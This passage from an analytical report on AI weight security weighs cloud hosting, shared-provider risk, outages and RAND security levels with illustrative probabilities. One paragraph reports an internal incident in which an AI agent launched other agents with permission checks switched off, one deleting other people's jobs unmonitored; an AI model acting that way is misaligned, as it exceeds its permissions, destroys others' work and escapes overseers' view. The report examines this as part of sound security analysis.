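Companies also have some choice about which breaches they disclose. As a listed company, Microsoft has to tell investors about serious incidents, and it reported the Russian intrusion in a stock-market filing. OpenAI, which was privately owned, did not disclose its 2023 breach publicly before a newspaper reported it. The Board, whose report on Microsoft is the most damning account of any provider, completed three reviews, none of them about an AI developer. Microsoft's record may therefore look worse partly because investigators have looked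 at it more closely.

The US government dissolved the Board in early 2025, so nobody is likely to repeat the exercise soon. *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, a 2026 brief from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes how little has replaced it. Companies can still decline to acknowledge incidents when no rule requires them to, and the brief cites Oracle's handling of a 2025 incident as an example.

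Counting flaws is no better than counting break-ins. A flaw in software that customers run themselves normally gets a public identifier, called a CVE number, so that they know to install the patch. Providers often don't number a flaw in their own cloud if customers don't have to do anything about it. In 2024 Microsoft and Google said they would start numbering critical cloud flaws, which the Atlantic Council points out are only a subset. Each company decides how severe its own flaws are.

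Mollema's discovery got a number under the newer practice, but there might be no public record of a slightly less serious flaw in the same system. A flaw without a number can't appear in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, which had 1,551 entries in March 2026. Google paid outside researchers more than $3.5 million in a year for reporting flaws in its cloud, but it doesn't have to disclose what they found.

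These gaps make cloud providers look worse than they are in a list of break-ins, because they are large, heavily attacked and closely watched. They look better than they are in a list of published flaws, which covers their customers' own software much more completely than the providers' services. Neither list gives a rate of theft that a developer could use to choose a host.

The individual cases are more useful. They show that a fault in a hyperscaler's control plane can affect nearly every customer, and that at least two waves of attacks hit organisations running software on their own servers but not the hosted versions. Weighing these risks requires some idea of who is attacking. Criminals often depend on published flaws and careless customers, while a state that discovered a flaw like Mollema's would have good reason to keep it secret.

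### No known theft from a hyperscaler

We know of no publicly confirmed case of someone stealing a frontier developer's weights from a hyperscaler, but this is very weak evidence in favor of cloud hosting.

Suppose the three large clouds have held frontier weights for a combined ten provider-years, where a provider-year is one provider holding them for one year. If the chance of a theft were 5% per provider per year, the chance of no theft in that time would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. A clean record would be more likely than not, even though a 5% annual risk is alarming when a theft can't be undone.

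That assumes every theft becomes public. If only one in five did, a 25% chance of theft per year would produce the same record. One in five is a plausible guess for thefts by states, given how many state attacks stay secret, according to RAND's experts. The clean record is better evidence about theft by criminals, who usually want to sell what they steal or demand a ransom, and either would be hard to hide.

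The developers' public complaints are about distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reported that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026. Because distillation uses a model's outputs, neither complaint shows how well the host guards the weights.

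The trouble the Chinese companies take to get a model's answers is some evidence that they don't have the weights, because they wouldn't need to do this if they did. But an intelligence service that had stolen a model might not share it with a commercial laboratory, since the laboratory could expose the theft. The companies might also want answers from a newer model than the stolen one.

A company's statement that it found no evidence of theft is only as reliable as its records. In 2023 Microsoft dated the start of the email theft to 15 May, but the Board heard that it may have begun earlier, because Microsoft normally kept logs for only 30 days. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face also had to correct its published account of the July attack. It changed both the stated duration of the attack and its description of the datasets involved.

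The Board recommended that providers log all access to their most sensitive keys and keep the logs while a key is in use and for at least two years afterward. It also wanted customers to get a free log of every access to their business data, including access by the provider's staff. If a host kept such logs for the weights, and the developer held a copy of the logs that the host couldn't alter, a clean record would be much better evidence that nobody had taken the weights.

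## One cloud provider holding the weights of several developers

A thief who had found the Entra ID flaw before Mollema did could have tried it on every AI developer that uses Azure. If it had worked on all of them, that would have been a common-mode failure, a single fault that defeats several parties' protection at once.

When one cloud provider holds the weights of several developers, a security failure there can lead to the theft of all their weights at once. If a developer instead stores its weights with several providers, a failure at any of them can lead to the theft of those weights, but other developers may be unaffected.

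Amazon is the clearest example of a shared provider. Its Bedrock service sells both OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft held exclusive rights to distribute OpenAI's models until April 2026, and AWS began to offer them on Bedrock one day after the two companies ended that arrangement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring*. On 1 December OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had grown faster on Bedrock than any other company's. Amazon doesn't plan to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic. Ruba Borno, an AWS executive, told Haranas (2026), in *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models*, that Bedrock offers more than a hundred models and that no single one suits every customer.

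AWS keeps different developers' models partly separate inside Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, each region has one deployment account for each company whose models Bedrock offers there. The Bedrock team owns and operates all these accounts, and the developers can't access them. A wrong setting in the account for OpenAI's models therefore shouldn't expose Claude, but a thief who took over the team's permissions might reach both.

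### Four developers with four hosts or one

Suppose, with invented numbers, that four developers each face a 2% chance a year of having their weights stolen. If each uses a different host, and the hosts fail independently, the expected number of thefts is 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 a year, or one every 12.5 years on average. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. The chance that all four lose their weights in the same year is 0.02⁴, or about one in six million.

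Now suppose all four use the same host. It also has a 2% chance of failing, and a failure exposes every developer. The expected number of thefts is still 0.08, which is 2% of four. But the chance of any theft is now only 2%, and any theft would take all four models.

Which arrangement is better depends on how the harm grows with the number of stolen models. If one stolen model is enough to cause the harm, the relevant risk is the chance of any theft, which sharing a host cuts by almost three quarters. This is probably the case when the thieves are criminals, since a gang that wanted help with hacking would get most of what it needed from one frontier model.

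Sharing a host is far worse if the harm is losing every developer's lead at once. If a foreign state steals one of a country's four best models, the country still has three that the state lacks. If the state steals all four together, the country has none that the state lacks, and the shared host raises the chance of that from almost zero to 2%.

The choice also makes no difference if a foreign state wants only the best model, because its chance of getting it is 2% either way.

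An individual developer has no reason to care whether other developers use the same provider. Its own risk is 2% either way, so it will choose on price, capacity and its own security. Only somebody responsible for the whole industry, such as a government, has a reason to ask what happens if several developers share a provider.

### Whether a shared host stays at 2%

A host with four developers' weights is a more valuable target than a host with one developer's, so the equal probabilities in the example may be wrong. The blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) used the term "monoculture penalty" for the extra risk that comes with a popular software product. It gave two reasons: attackers prefer common products, and a virus spreads quickly among machines that run the same one. Only the first reason applies to hosting, because a thief can steal weights without spreading a virus.

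Sharing a host makes at least one theft more likely only if the shared host attracts more effort from attackers than the separate hosts would in total, or is easier to break into. If four gangs each attack a different developer's host, with independent 2% chances of success, the chance that at least one gets in is 7.8%. The chance is the same if all four attack a shared host instead and each still has an independent 2% chance.

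The limit is much lower for the other measures. Once the shared host's risk passes 2%, each developer is worse off than it was alone, and the expected number of thefts is higher too. At 5%, the chance of at least one theft is still lower than with separate hosts, but the expected number of thefts has risen from 0.08 to 0.20. A developer looking after its own interests would leave a shared host at a much lower level of risk than a government worried about even one theft would want it to.

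Sharing a host can also lower the risk. Four developers' fees can pay for one strong defence, and when the host learns from an attack on one customer, it can fix the flaw for all of them. Microsoft's fix for the Entra ID flaw protected every customer. If the shared host's risk fell to 1%, the expected number of thefts would halve to 0.04, and each developer would be safer than with its own host. The chance of all four losing their weights would be 1%, still far higher than with separate hosts.

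Holding several developers' weights probably makes a hyperscaler only modestly more attractive to thieves. Amazon and Microsoft already hold data from governments and banks, so the most capable states have plenty of reason to attack them anyway. A second set of weights would make a bigger difference at a small cloud that did little except run AI.

### Which faults cross from one customer to another

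In the example, any failure at the shared host exposes all four developers, but many real failures wouldn't. If one developer misconfigures its storage, or a thief steals the password of one of its engineers, the other three lose nothing. Someone who breaks into a data centre threatens only the developers whose models run in that building.

An attacker can reach several customers through one fault when it lies in something they all depend on. The control plane is the most serious case, as the stolen signing key of 2023 and the Entra ID flaw showed. Another is the hypervisor, the software that separates customers' virtual machines on a shared server. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports that participants in a workshop for the US Air Force warned about hypervisors, because an attacker who takes control of one controls every virtual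 machine on the server.

RAND's SL3 rule against sharing machines with other organisations should contain a hypervisor attack. If Anthropic rents whole servers, a thief who breaks the hypervisor on one of them finds only Claude's weights. The servers that run OpenAI's models would still have the same flaw, but the thief would need a second attack to exploit it.

Suppose that only a quarter of each developer's 2% risk comes from faults that cross between customers. The shared host then has a 0.5% chance of a failure that exposes every developer's weights, and each developer has a separate 1.5% chance of losing its weights in some other way. The chance of at least one theft is 6.3%, only slightly below the 7.8% with separate hosts, and the chance of all four developers losing their weights is 0.5%.

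Separate hosts would also share some faults. The Atlantic Council points out that different companies' clouds can have similar flaws because their engineers use the same open-source software or similar designs. In July 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which lets programs in isolated containers use Nvidia's chips. The flaw could let a program break out of its container, and it affected customers whichever cloud they used. There is no system for checking whether a flaw in one cloud also exists in others.

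If four separate hosts had a 0.5% chance of failing together through such a flaw, and a 1.5% chance each of failing alone, there would be the same 6.3% chance that at least one fails and 0.5% chance that all four do. The real difference between sharing a host and using separate ones is therefore smaller than in the simple example.

### Several developers on the same several clouds

Frontier developers each use several clouds, and they share those clouds with one another. Suppose four developers all keep their weights on the same three clouds, and each cloud has an independent 2% chance per year of a breach in which thieves take every customer's weights. The chance of at least one theft in a year would be 5.9%, and each theft would include all four developers' models.

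| Arrangement | Expected thefts a year | Chance of any theft | Chance of losing all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent hosts | 0.08 | 7.8% | Almost zero |
| One host, all faults shared | 0.08 | 2% | 2% |
| One host, a quarter of the risk shared | 0.08 | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Three hosts, each with all four developers | 0.24 | 5.9% | 5.9% |

When every developer uses the same three clouds, the expected number of thefts triples and the chance of losing everything is highest. This arrangement lacks the benefit of one shared host, which leaves fewer places that can fail, and the benefit of separate hosts, which limit how much is stolen in each failure.

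The real pattern is a milder version of this, since Anthropic and OpenAI both use Microsoft and Amazon. If both providers hold readable copies of both companies' weights, and each provider has the invented 2% yearly chance of a failure that crosses between customers, the chance that a single failure exposes both developers is about 4% a year. If each developer had its own separate host instead, the chance that both lose their weights in the same year would be 0.04%.

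The 4% figure is too high for a real failure of this kind, because few faults cross between customers and the thief would still have to copy the weights out. But the hundredfold difference comes from the two companies sharing hosts, so it would shrink only if they stopped sharing them or if separate clouds turned out to fail together often.

### The software monoculture debate

Security experts argued over a similar question in the early 2000s, when almost everyone used Windows. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, compared this to planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. They distinguished having spare computers from having different kinds of computers, because spares help when parts fail at random but not against an attack that works on all of them. According to Slashdot, the report led to Dan Geer losing his job at a security firm that had Microsoft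 as a major customer. An industry association that had campaigned against Microsoft's monopoly published the report, but said the experts had reached their conclusions independently.

In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), Dave Aucsmith replied that diversity has a cost. An airline standardises its aircraft because that makes them cheaper to buy and maintain, even though a design fault could then ground the whole fleet.

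Schneier co-wrote the 2003 report, but by the time of *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) he thought the argument had serious flaws. Experts can protect one system better than less expert staff can protect two. Two systems are also hardly more diverse than one. And computers that run the same software still differ in their settings and networks, which is why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims.

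His point about settings doesn't apply well to the control plane. Firewalls and update habits vary between customers, so they can stop a worm at some companies, but they would have made no difference against the Entra ID flaw. His point about expertise applies much better, because it is the same argument the hyperscalers make for themselves.

The small number of suppliers also limits diversity. Bradner (2004) accepted that a company with operating systems from ten unrelated vendors would have only about a tenth of its machines at risk from any one flaw, but thought it nearly impossible to find more than three suitable vendors. Developers who want a very large cloud have the same problem because there are only three hyperscalers. If four developers each use one, at least two have to share.

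The 2003 report supports separating the developers less than it first appears to. Geer and his colleagues worried mostly about millions of home and office computers, whose owners couldn't defend them and which could infect each other. They thought a society could protect unique and valuable targets with enough trained people. A few systems full of frontier weights are much more like those targets than like home computers. This supports guarding the weights in a few places, though Microsoft's signing key was also such a target, and hackers still got it.

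The Air Force workshop produced a more useful way to think about hosting. Its participants, who were considering whether all the service's desktop computers should run virtually the same software, sorted attacks by the kind of mistake that makes them possible:

- Configuration attacks use wrong settings. Standard software helps here, because experts can set it up once and lock it. A developer that uses a cloud's ready-made protections benefits in the same way.
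- Technology attacks use flaws in the software itself. Standard software makes these worse, because the same flaw is everywhere. Several developers on one cloud face this problem.
- Trust attacks start from one compromised machine and spread to others that trust it. Diversity makes these worse, because the attacker can pick whichever machine is weakest. A developer whose clouds all accept the same engineers' credentials has this problem.

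The participants believed, without good data, that configuration attacks were the most common, so they recommended that the Air Force go ahead with standard software. They also warned that a state won't bother with subtle attacks while obvious ones work, so today's attacks are a poor guide to later ones. If that is right, developers that secure their own settings should expect capable attackers to look harder for flaws in the cloud platform those developers share.

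The workshop's remedy was to make small random changes to each copy of a program, so that an attack written for one copy would probably crash another. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) argued that standard software combined with this kind of automatic variation is a sensible defence. The closest equivalent for AI hosting may be a single well-built platform on which each developer has its own keys and approves changes to its own machines. A thief who stole one developer's key could not use it on another's weights.

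### What cloud outages can tell us

Outages are the most visible sign of how much companies depend on the same provider. A failure in Amazon's Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025 disrupted Slack, Snapchat and many other services for more than 15 hours, according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025).

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the programs that maintain the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database many other Amazon services rely on. One of these programs ran unusually slowly and replaced a newer set of addresses with an old one. Another then deleted the old set because it was out of date, which left no addresses. Programs that needed a new connection to the database couldn't find it for almost three hours, and some of Amazon's own systems took much longer to recover.

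The effects spread beyond Virginia. Some customers couldn't sign in to Amazon's management website in other regions, and a data-analysis service rejected some users' credentials worldwide because it relied on a system in Virginia. Separate regions can thus depend on the same systems, so a developer that stores its weights in several regions for safety should know which systems those regions share.

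But a provider's outage record may be a poor guide to how hard it is to steal from. The faults in October stopped customers from reaching their own data but didn't give anybody else access to it, and virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy. In the 2023 email theft, by contrast, the service worked normally while the hackers read people's mail.

The causes are usually different too. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, attributes the year's major failures mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems rather than cyberattacks. In November, a software bug overwhelmed Microsoft's servers and took down its email, document and meeting services for more than 24 hours, affecting OpenAI and Anthropic among other customers. Both companies therefore depend on Microsoft for office work as well as for selling their models.

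Simultaneous outages may not have a shared cause. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down on the morning of 3 September 2026, which Walker called unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026). SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that an outage at its Memphis computing centre had affected its partners. Anthropic, which gets capacity from SpaceX, blamed an infrastructure problem, and OpenAI blamed a routing error. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that nobody had confirmed a common cause.

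Outages still affect the risk of theft because they give developers a reason to keep their weights in more places. In March 2026 drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and customers had to move their work to other Amazon sites. A developer that wants to keep running after such an event needs its model available somewhere else, preferably with another provider, which gives thieves another site to target. The developer could reduce this risk by storing only an encrypted copy at the backup site and keeping the key elsewhere until it needs the site. The backup machines couldn't serve customers until they had the key, so switching over would take longer.

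## The alternatives: self-run data centres, smaller clouds and isolated sites

Most of the places where a developer could run its models outside the hyperscalers also belong to other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have ordered data centres for their own use, but other companies build or run them. Smaller clouds and at least one rival developer rent out machines. Google is the main exception, because it runs its models mostly in data centres it operates itself.

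The risk of theft under each option depends most on who runs the building, who holds the keys that decrypt the weights, how many outside staff work near the machines, and how long the host's security team has been doing the job.

### Data centres built for one developer

OpenAI announced Stargate, its data-centre programme, in January 2025 with the investors SoftBank and MGX and the software company Oracle. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe built the data centre buildings, and Oracle runs the machines and rents them to OpenAI. In November 2025, Anthropic said it would spend $50 billion on data centres in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a much smaller cloud company than Amazon or Microsoft.

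Each of these data centres has an outside host, though people often call them the developers' own. Oracle has much more experience than Fluidstack in guarding other companies' data, but the Atlantic Council cited Oracle's handling of a 2025 security incident as its example of a provider reluctant to admit an incident.

Such a site has only one customer, so a thief can't rent a neighbouring machine, and a flaw that lets an intruder cross from one customer to another is much less useful. But if Oracle managed Abilene with the same accounts and tools as its public cloud, an intruder in Oracle's control plane might still reach OpenAI's machines. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published who holds the keys at these sites or whose staff can log in.

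New sites also bring in people an established site wouldn't need. OpenAI began running work at Abilene while builders were still finishing other buildings there. Somebody who wants to plant a device could easily hide among the construction workers, and the guards have had little time to learn who belongs on the site. Another Stargate site is in Abu Dhabi, where the local government could send in its own officers regardless of OpenAI's contract.

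A developer could go further by buying the building and hiring its own guards and technicians. This would remove the host, including the executives and engineers who worry critics such as Habryka. The developer would still have its own weak points. Thiergart said in May 2025 that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which data centre security doesn't protect.

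The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a recent failure inside Anthropic. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other people's jobs. Anthropic's monitoring didn't cover that employee or those agents, so the company noticed only because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent deleted them by mistake but has no record to confirm this. Nothing suggests that the agents touched any weights, but a developer with such a gap in its monitoring would still have it in a data centre it owned.

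### Smaller clouds and a rival's machines

Smaller clouds have some security advantages. They often rent out whole servers and leave the customer to install the software, so their staff have less reason to touch a running model. They also offer fewer services, so they have fewer hidden connections of the kind that caused the Entra ID flaw. A customer that pays Nscale $45 billion can probably insist on its own cameras, its own copy of the access logs and simulated break-ins, none of which it could easily get from Amazon.

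Security teams at smaller clouds are small and new. Nscale, for example, launched in 2024 and is still hiring guards and technicians while rapidly opening sites.

According to the blog commentary, Anthropic warned in its August report that attackers have more ways in as new computing capacity comes online at providers whose security is unevenly developed. This is one of the few public statements by a developer about differences between its hosts. Anthropic didn't name the weaker hosts, but they are more likely to be recent additions than Amazon or Google.

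The report lists ten controls that Anthropic uses to protect weights, and at least three depend on what the host's systems can do. Anthropic restricts where the weights may be kept in cloud storage, requires users of powerful cloud accounts to log in again every hour, and rejects sensitive commands from unapproved network locations. The hyperscalers sell ready-made tools for all three. At a smaller cloud, Anthropic might have to build some of these tools itself.

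Anthropic also rents capacity at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built by Elon Musk's AI company xAI. SpaceX has since taken over xAI, including the data centre and the Grok models, so Anthropic's weights may sit in a building run by a direct competitor. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also compete with Anthropic, but they have rented machines to rivals for many years and would lose a huge business if customers stopped trusting them. SpaceX has much less cloud revenue to lose.

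That doesn't make theft by SpaceX likely, since SpaceX would risk lawsuits, criminal charges and losing the rent. But Anthropic says its protections are meant to stop corporate espionage and are not sufficient against sophisticated insiders, and a competitor that controls the building could be both a corporate spy and a sophisticated insider. A developer in this position has a strong reason to use confidential computing and keep the encryption keys itself.

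A developer could also choose which models to send to the newest hosts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes enhanced protections for Claude Opus 4.6, including controls against weight theft, and a lighter set for Claude Sonnet 4. If a developer ran only its older models at the newest hosts, a theft there would do much less damage. But customers mostly want the newest model, and serving them is usually why the developer needed the extra capacity.

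### Google as developer and host

Google needs no outside company to serve its Gemini models because it develops the models, designs many of the chips and operates the cloud. Its security organisation has also spent well over a decade preparing for state hackers like those who broke into the company in 2009.

A developer that runs its own data centres gives a thief one fewer organisation to infiltrate, but it still has insiders. Linwei Ding, the engineer convicted of stealing Google's trade secrets, worked for a company that was both developer and host. In an arrangement like Anthropic's with Amazon, the developer can at least act as a check on the host by holding the keys or refusing to approve a change. At Google, one chief executive runs both sides, so the company has to create that separation internally.

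Google also keeps some copies of its weights outside its own data centres. It sells Gemini on equipment that it installs in customers' buildings, including sites with no internet connection, so those copies depend on the customer's guards.

OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't copy Google's position without becoming cloud companies. The table sets it beside the options they do have.

| Where the weights run | Who runs the building | Who can hold the keys | Outside staff | The host's security team |
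|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | The provider | The provider if it manages the service, otherwise the developer | Many, across many sites | Very large and long established |
| Site built for one developer | Usually a cloud company | Not public | Host's staff and builders | Experienced at Oracle, newer at Fluidstack |
| Smaller cloud | The cloud company or its landlord | The developer, if the hardware allows it | Fewer, but less tested | Small and new |
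| SpaceX's Colossus 1 | A rival developer | Not public | The rival's staff | New to guarding other companies' models |
| Google, for Gemini | Google | Google | Mainly contractors | Very large and long established |
| Developer's own building | The developer | The developer | Builders and repair contractors | New |

The option in the last row requires trusting the fewest organisations but probably has the least experienced security staff. A developer that fears its host's executives should prefer it, while one that mainly fears criminals would usually do better with a hyperscaler, at least for the first few years.

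### The theft that Gladstone AI heard about

The most direct public claim that somebody has already stolen from an AI data centre comes from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. The brothers Edouard and Jeremie Harris spent a year on the firm's report, which they released in 2025. They and former special forces members who specialise in cyberespionage also visited a data centre run by a leading American technology company.

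According to TIME, which saw a redacted version, the brothers learned of an attack on a top US technology company's AI data centre in which intellectual property was stolen, while talking to national security officials and data-centre operators. They also heard of an attack on a similar site that targeted a single component and would have shut the site down for months if it had worked.

Outsiders can't check the theft. TIME's account doesn't identify the company, the thief, the date or what was stolen. "Intellectual property" could mean weights, but could equally mean chip designs or documents like those Ding took. The story also reached the public through the brothers and then a journalist. Still, the claim is believable, because the brothers had access to people who would know, and RAND's experts said that most top-tier state attacks never become public.

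Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show which kind of host is safer. A theft from Amazon or Microsoft would be evidence against the hyperscalers, but a theft from a developer running its own site would be evidence for them.

Other claims in the report are slightly easier to test. A former OpenAI researcher told the brothers about two weaknesses that would let a state steal weights, one of which had gone unfixed for months after someone reported it on the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that the claims seemed outdated and that it was unclear what they referred to. The brothers also wrote that security at frontier developers had improved somewhat in the previous year but remained completely inadequate against states. Anthropic's 2026 admission supports that judgement.

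Much of the rest of the report concerns sabotage. It claims that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months or more, and that China makes many of the replacement parts. Sabotage doesn't help a thief get the weights, but it is a reason not to keep everything at one well-guarded site, where a single cheap attack could stop the whole service.

Edouard Harris told TIME that dozens of sites could end up as "stranded assets" because their owners can't upgrade them to the necessary security. He and his brother thought this applied to Stargate too. If they are right, a developer that wants a site to resist theft by states has to decide that before construction starts.

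### What Anthropic concedes

Anthropic admitted in a report published on 14 August 2026 that its safeguards fall short against sophisticated insiders and states, The Next Web reported. The report covers the period up to 15 July. The company claims to secure its model weights adequately only against criminal groups, hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause) and corporate spies.

Anthropic gives two reasons besides the uneven security of new hosts to expect the problem to get worse. Models are improving faster than defences, and stealing the weights becomes more attractive as developers make it harder to misuse or imitate a model through its normal interface, for example by checking customers' identities. Better protection against distillation could therefore push some attackers towards the data centres.

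Outsiders can't easily judge how well the ten controls work. The controls include approval by two people for any access to the weights, limits on outgoing bandwidth, and a rule that only approved programs can run. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but redacted them, and the public can't tell which six. This secrecy is reasonable, and RAND tells developers at SL4 to treat the details of their weight security as sensitive. But customers and governments comparing hosts then have to rely on the developer's word.

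The admission covers every place where Anthropic keeps its weights, so it is evidence that hosting with a hyperscaler does not yet protect a developer from a determined state. It gives no reason to think that the same developer would protect its weights better on its own.

### What SL4 and SL5 require

RAND's two highest security levels assume an attacker with a stock of flaws unknown to defenders. Patching can't stop such an attacker, so the design has to keep the weights safe even when some of its parts fail.

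SL4 uses four independent layers of security. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has a 50% chance of getting through each layer. Four independent layers would cut its chance of getting through all of them to about 6%, and the eight layers that RAND requires at SL5 would cut it to 0.4%. If one flaw opened every layer, the chance would stay at 50% regardless of the number of layers.

RAND also stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the most important points. If a program limits how much data leaves a site, an intruder who takes over the computer it runs on can switch off the limit. A device that physically can't send data any faster doesn't have this weakness. RAND therefore requires critical protections at SL4 to be in hardware, and warns that this may change how companies set up data centres.

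A strict limit on output suits some uses far better than others. RAND's suggested SL4 cap would let about 50 gigabytes a year leave a site that holds a one-terabyte model. With 1,000 researchers, each would get roughly 137 kilobytes a day, or about 23,000 words of plain text. They could work within that limit if they kept large files inside the site. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps, with some finding them extremely useful and easy to live with, and others expecting them to fail to stop theft and to badly disrupt legitimate work.

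SL5 goes much further:

- Weights that aren't serving customers stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, and nobody may enter without supervision.
- Staff switch off most communication equipment at the hardware level and regularly inspect devices.
- Suppliers of hardware and software have to be extremely reliable, or the developer has to make the product itself.
- Nobody keeps a spare key, so losing the key means losing that copy of the weights.
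- Every answer takes the same time to compute, because small differences in timing can reveal information about the model.

Several of these measures reduce the quality of the service. If every answer must take the same time, quick answers must be delayed to match slow ones. Staff also can't connect an outside device to the isolated network to diagnose a fault, even one that has stopped the service.

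RAND exempted production from full isolation because it had no complete solution for serving customers at SL5. It proposed developing a device similar to a hardware security module, which uses a secret key without revealing it. The new device would hold the weights, accept questions and release only answers. RAND avoided measures that depended on unproven science, but much of the equipment still had to be developed. It concluded in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

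The experts behind the study disagreed most about these two levels. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously obstruct a top state's highest-priority operations. If the second group is right, an SL5 site would still make theft slower and more expensive, but it would not be secure.

### Work on SL5 since 2024

The task force that Thiergart leads with Phil Reiner, head of the Institute for Security and Technology, is the main public attempt to make SL5 possible. In May 2025 it had around 40 members from across the industry and aimed to give American developers the option of SL5 by about spring 2028. Thiergart said the necessary construction and engineering should happen in one or two years and that the work had started perhaps three years late.

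She guessed then, based on her contact with the companies, that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. In December 2026, the *Financial Times*' sources put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Comparing estimates from different people gives only a rough measure of progress, but developers clearly haven't moved quickly enough to reach SL5 soon.

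Thiergart also said it was still a basic open question whether a developer could keep answering requests at SL5 at all. She proposed making the systems far simpler, since every extra component gives an attacker something else to try. This is hard for a hyperscaler, whose cloud is useful largely because it offers so many connected services.

Companies' stated aims are lower. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can fully automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The policy says that by then a developer should be able to argue that stealing its weights wouldn't make even people backed by top states much more dangerous. But RAND designed SL4 to withstand states' standard operations and SL5 to withstand their top-priority ones, and stealing a model that could automate AI research would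 surely be a top priority. The recommended level therefore looks too low for Anthropic's own goal, though the policy says that the requirement depends on who the attackers are.

Anthropic doesn't promise to reach even SL4 unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer slows down, careless ones will set the pace of AI development. This argument is fairly good if any frontier model would serve a thief's purpose, because a state that couldn't steal from Anthropic could steal from another developer. It is weaker if Anthropic has the best model, since the state couldn't steal an equivalent one elsewhere. Anthropic does plan "moonshot" research into security against the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all critical AI development and search the logs for signs of trouble from employees and its own AI systems.

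An isolated site that keeps out spies but lets thousands of AI agents work next to the weights would not protect against theft by those agents. Thiergart argued that developers should treat their models as a new type of insider, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 lists weight security among the measures that limit what the company's own models can do internally.

### Who should build an isolated site

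Each candidate has strengths the others lack. A hyperscaler already knows how to run guarded buildings, and Amazon and Microsoft operate separate clouds for classified American government work. A developer understands the software that uses the weights and can change its own researchers' habits. A government knows how foreign intelligence services operate and can test a site with people as skilled as those services' staff, whom private companies find hard to hire.

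A hyperscaler that built the site alone would have trouble meeting the requirement for independent layers. If Amazon designed the chips, wrote the software that isolates them, employed the guards and kept the logs, one corrupted executive or one flaw in its control plane might defeat several layers at once. A developer working alone would have the same problem and less experience.

Sharing the work among partners protects the weights only if a thief would need to corrupt all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a spy has independent 20% chances of corrupting the host and the developer. If either could release the weights alone, the spy would have a 36% chance of success, compared with 4% if the release required both. Ordinary cloud contracts can be closer to the first arrangement, because the developer's engineers and the host's managed service may each have their own access to the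 weights.

The most promising design is therefore a partnership in which a hyperscaler runs the building, the developer holds the keys and approves the software, and a government team attacks the site to find its weaknesses. The government doesn't need a copy of the weights or a key to do this, and giving it either would create another way to steal the weights. Governments lose secrets too. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a large collection of classified documents from US National Security Agency systems that had the kind of protection SL5 is supposed to match.

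Thiergart thinks that companies can reach SL4 on their own but that SL5 will require developers, hyperscalers and the government to work together. She suggested that governments could reward progress with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules, and could pay for intelligence agencies to test the sites. These incentives would be useful because an individual developer has to accept a slower service, while much of the benefit of better security goes to everyone else.

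### What it would cost in speed

Copying the government's existing methods for classified work would be slow. Thiergart said that American security clearances take too long for AI companies and that a very high proportion of their technical staff aren't US citizens. She thought it unrealistic to replace those staff or to move the best engineers to a remote data centre. She preferred new forms of vetting and technical controls that would make up for a less restricted workforce and imported equipment.

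The burden of isolation depends heavily on what the site is for. RAND expects SL4 to require much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. A developer could limit those sacrifices by isolating only the models it doesn't sell, which don't have to run in three clouds or on several continents. Anthropic has one such model, called Model 2, which it has no plans to release, according to The Next Web.

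An isolated site protects a model much less if the model is also on sale. In the earlier example of a strong state, the assumed chance of theft was 40% through the developer and 30% through each of three clouds, for a total of 79%. If an isolated research site cut the developer's figure to 10%, the total would fall only to 69%, because the three clouds would still hold working copies. For an unreleased model kept only at the isolated site, the total would be 14.5% if the site itself added a 5% risk to the developer's 10%.

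On these invented figures, a developer can protect a model very well in the months before release and then lose most of that protection on the day it starts selling the model through every large cloud.
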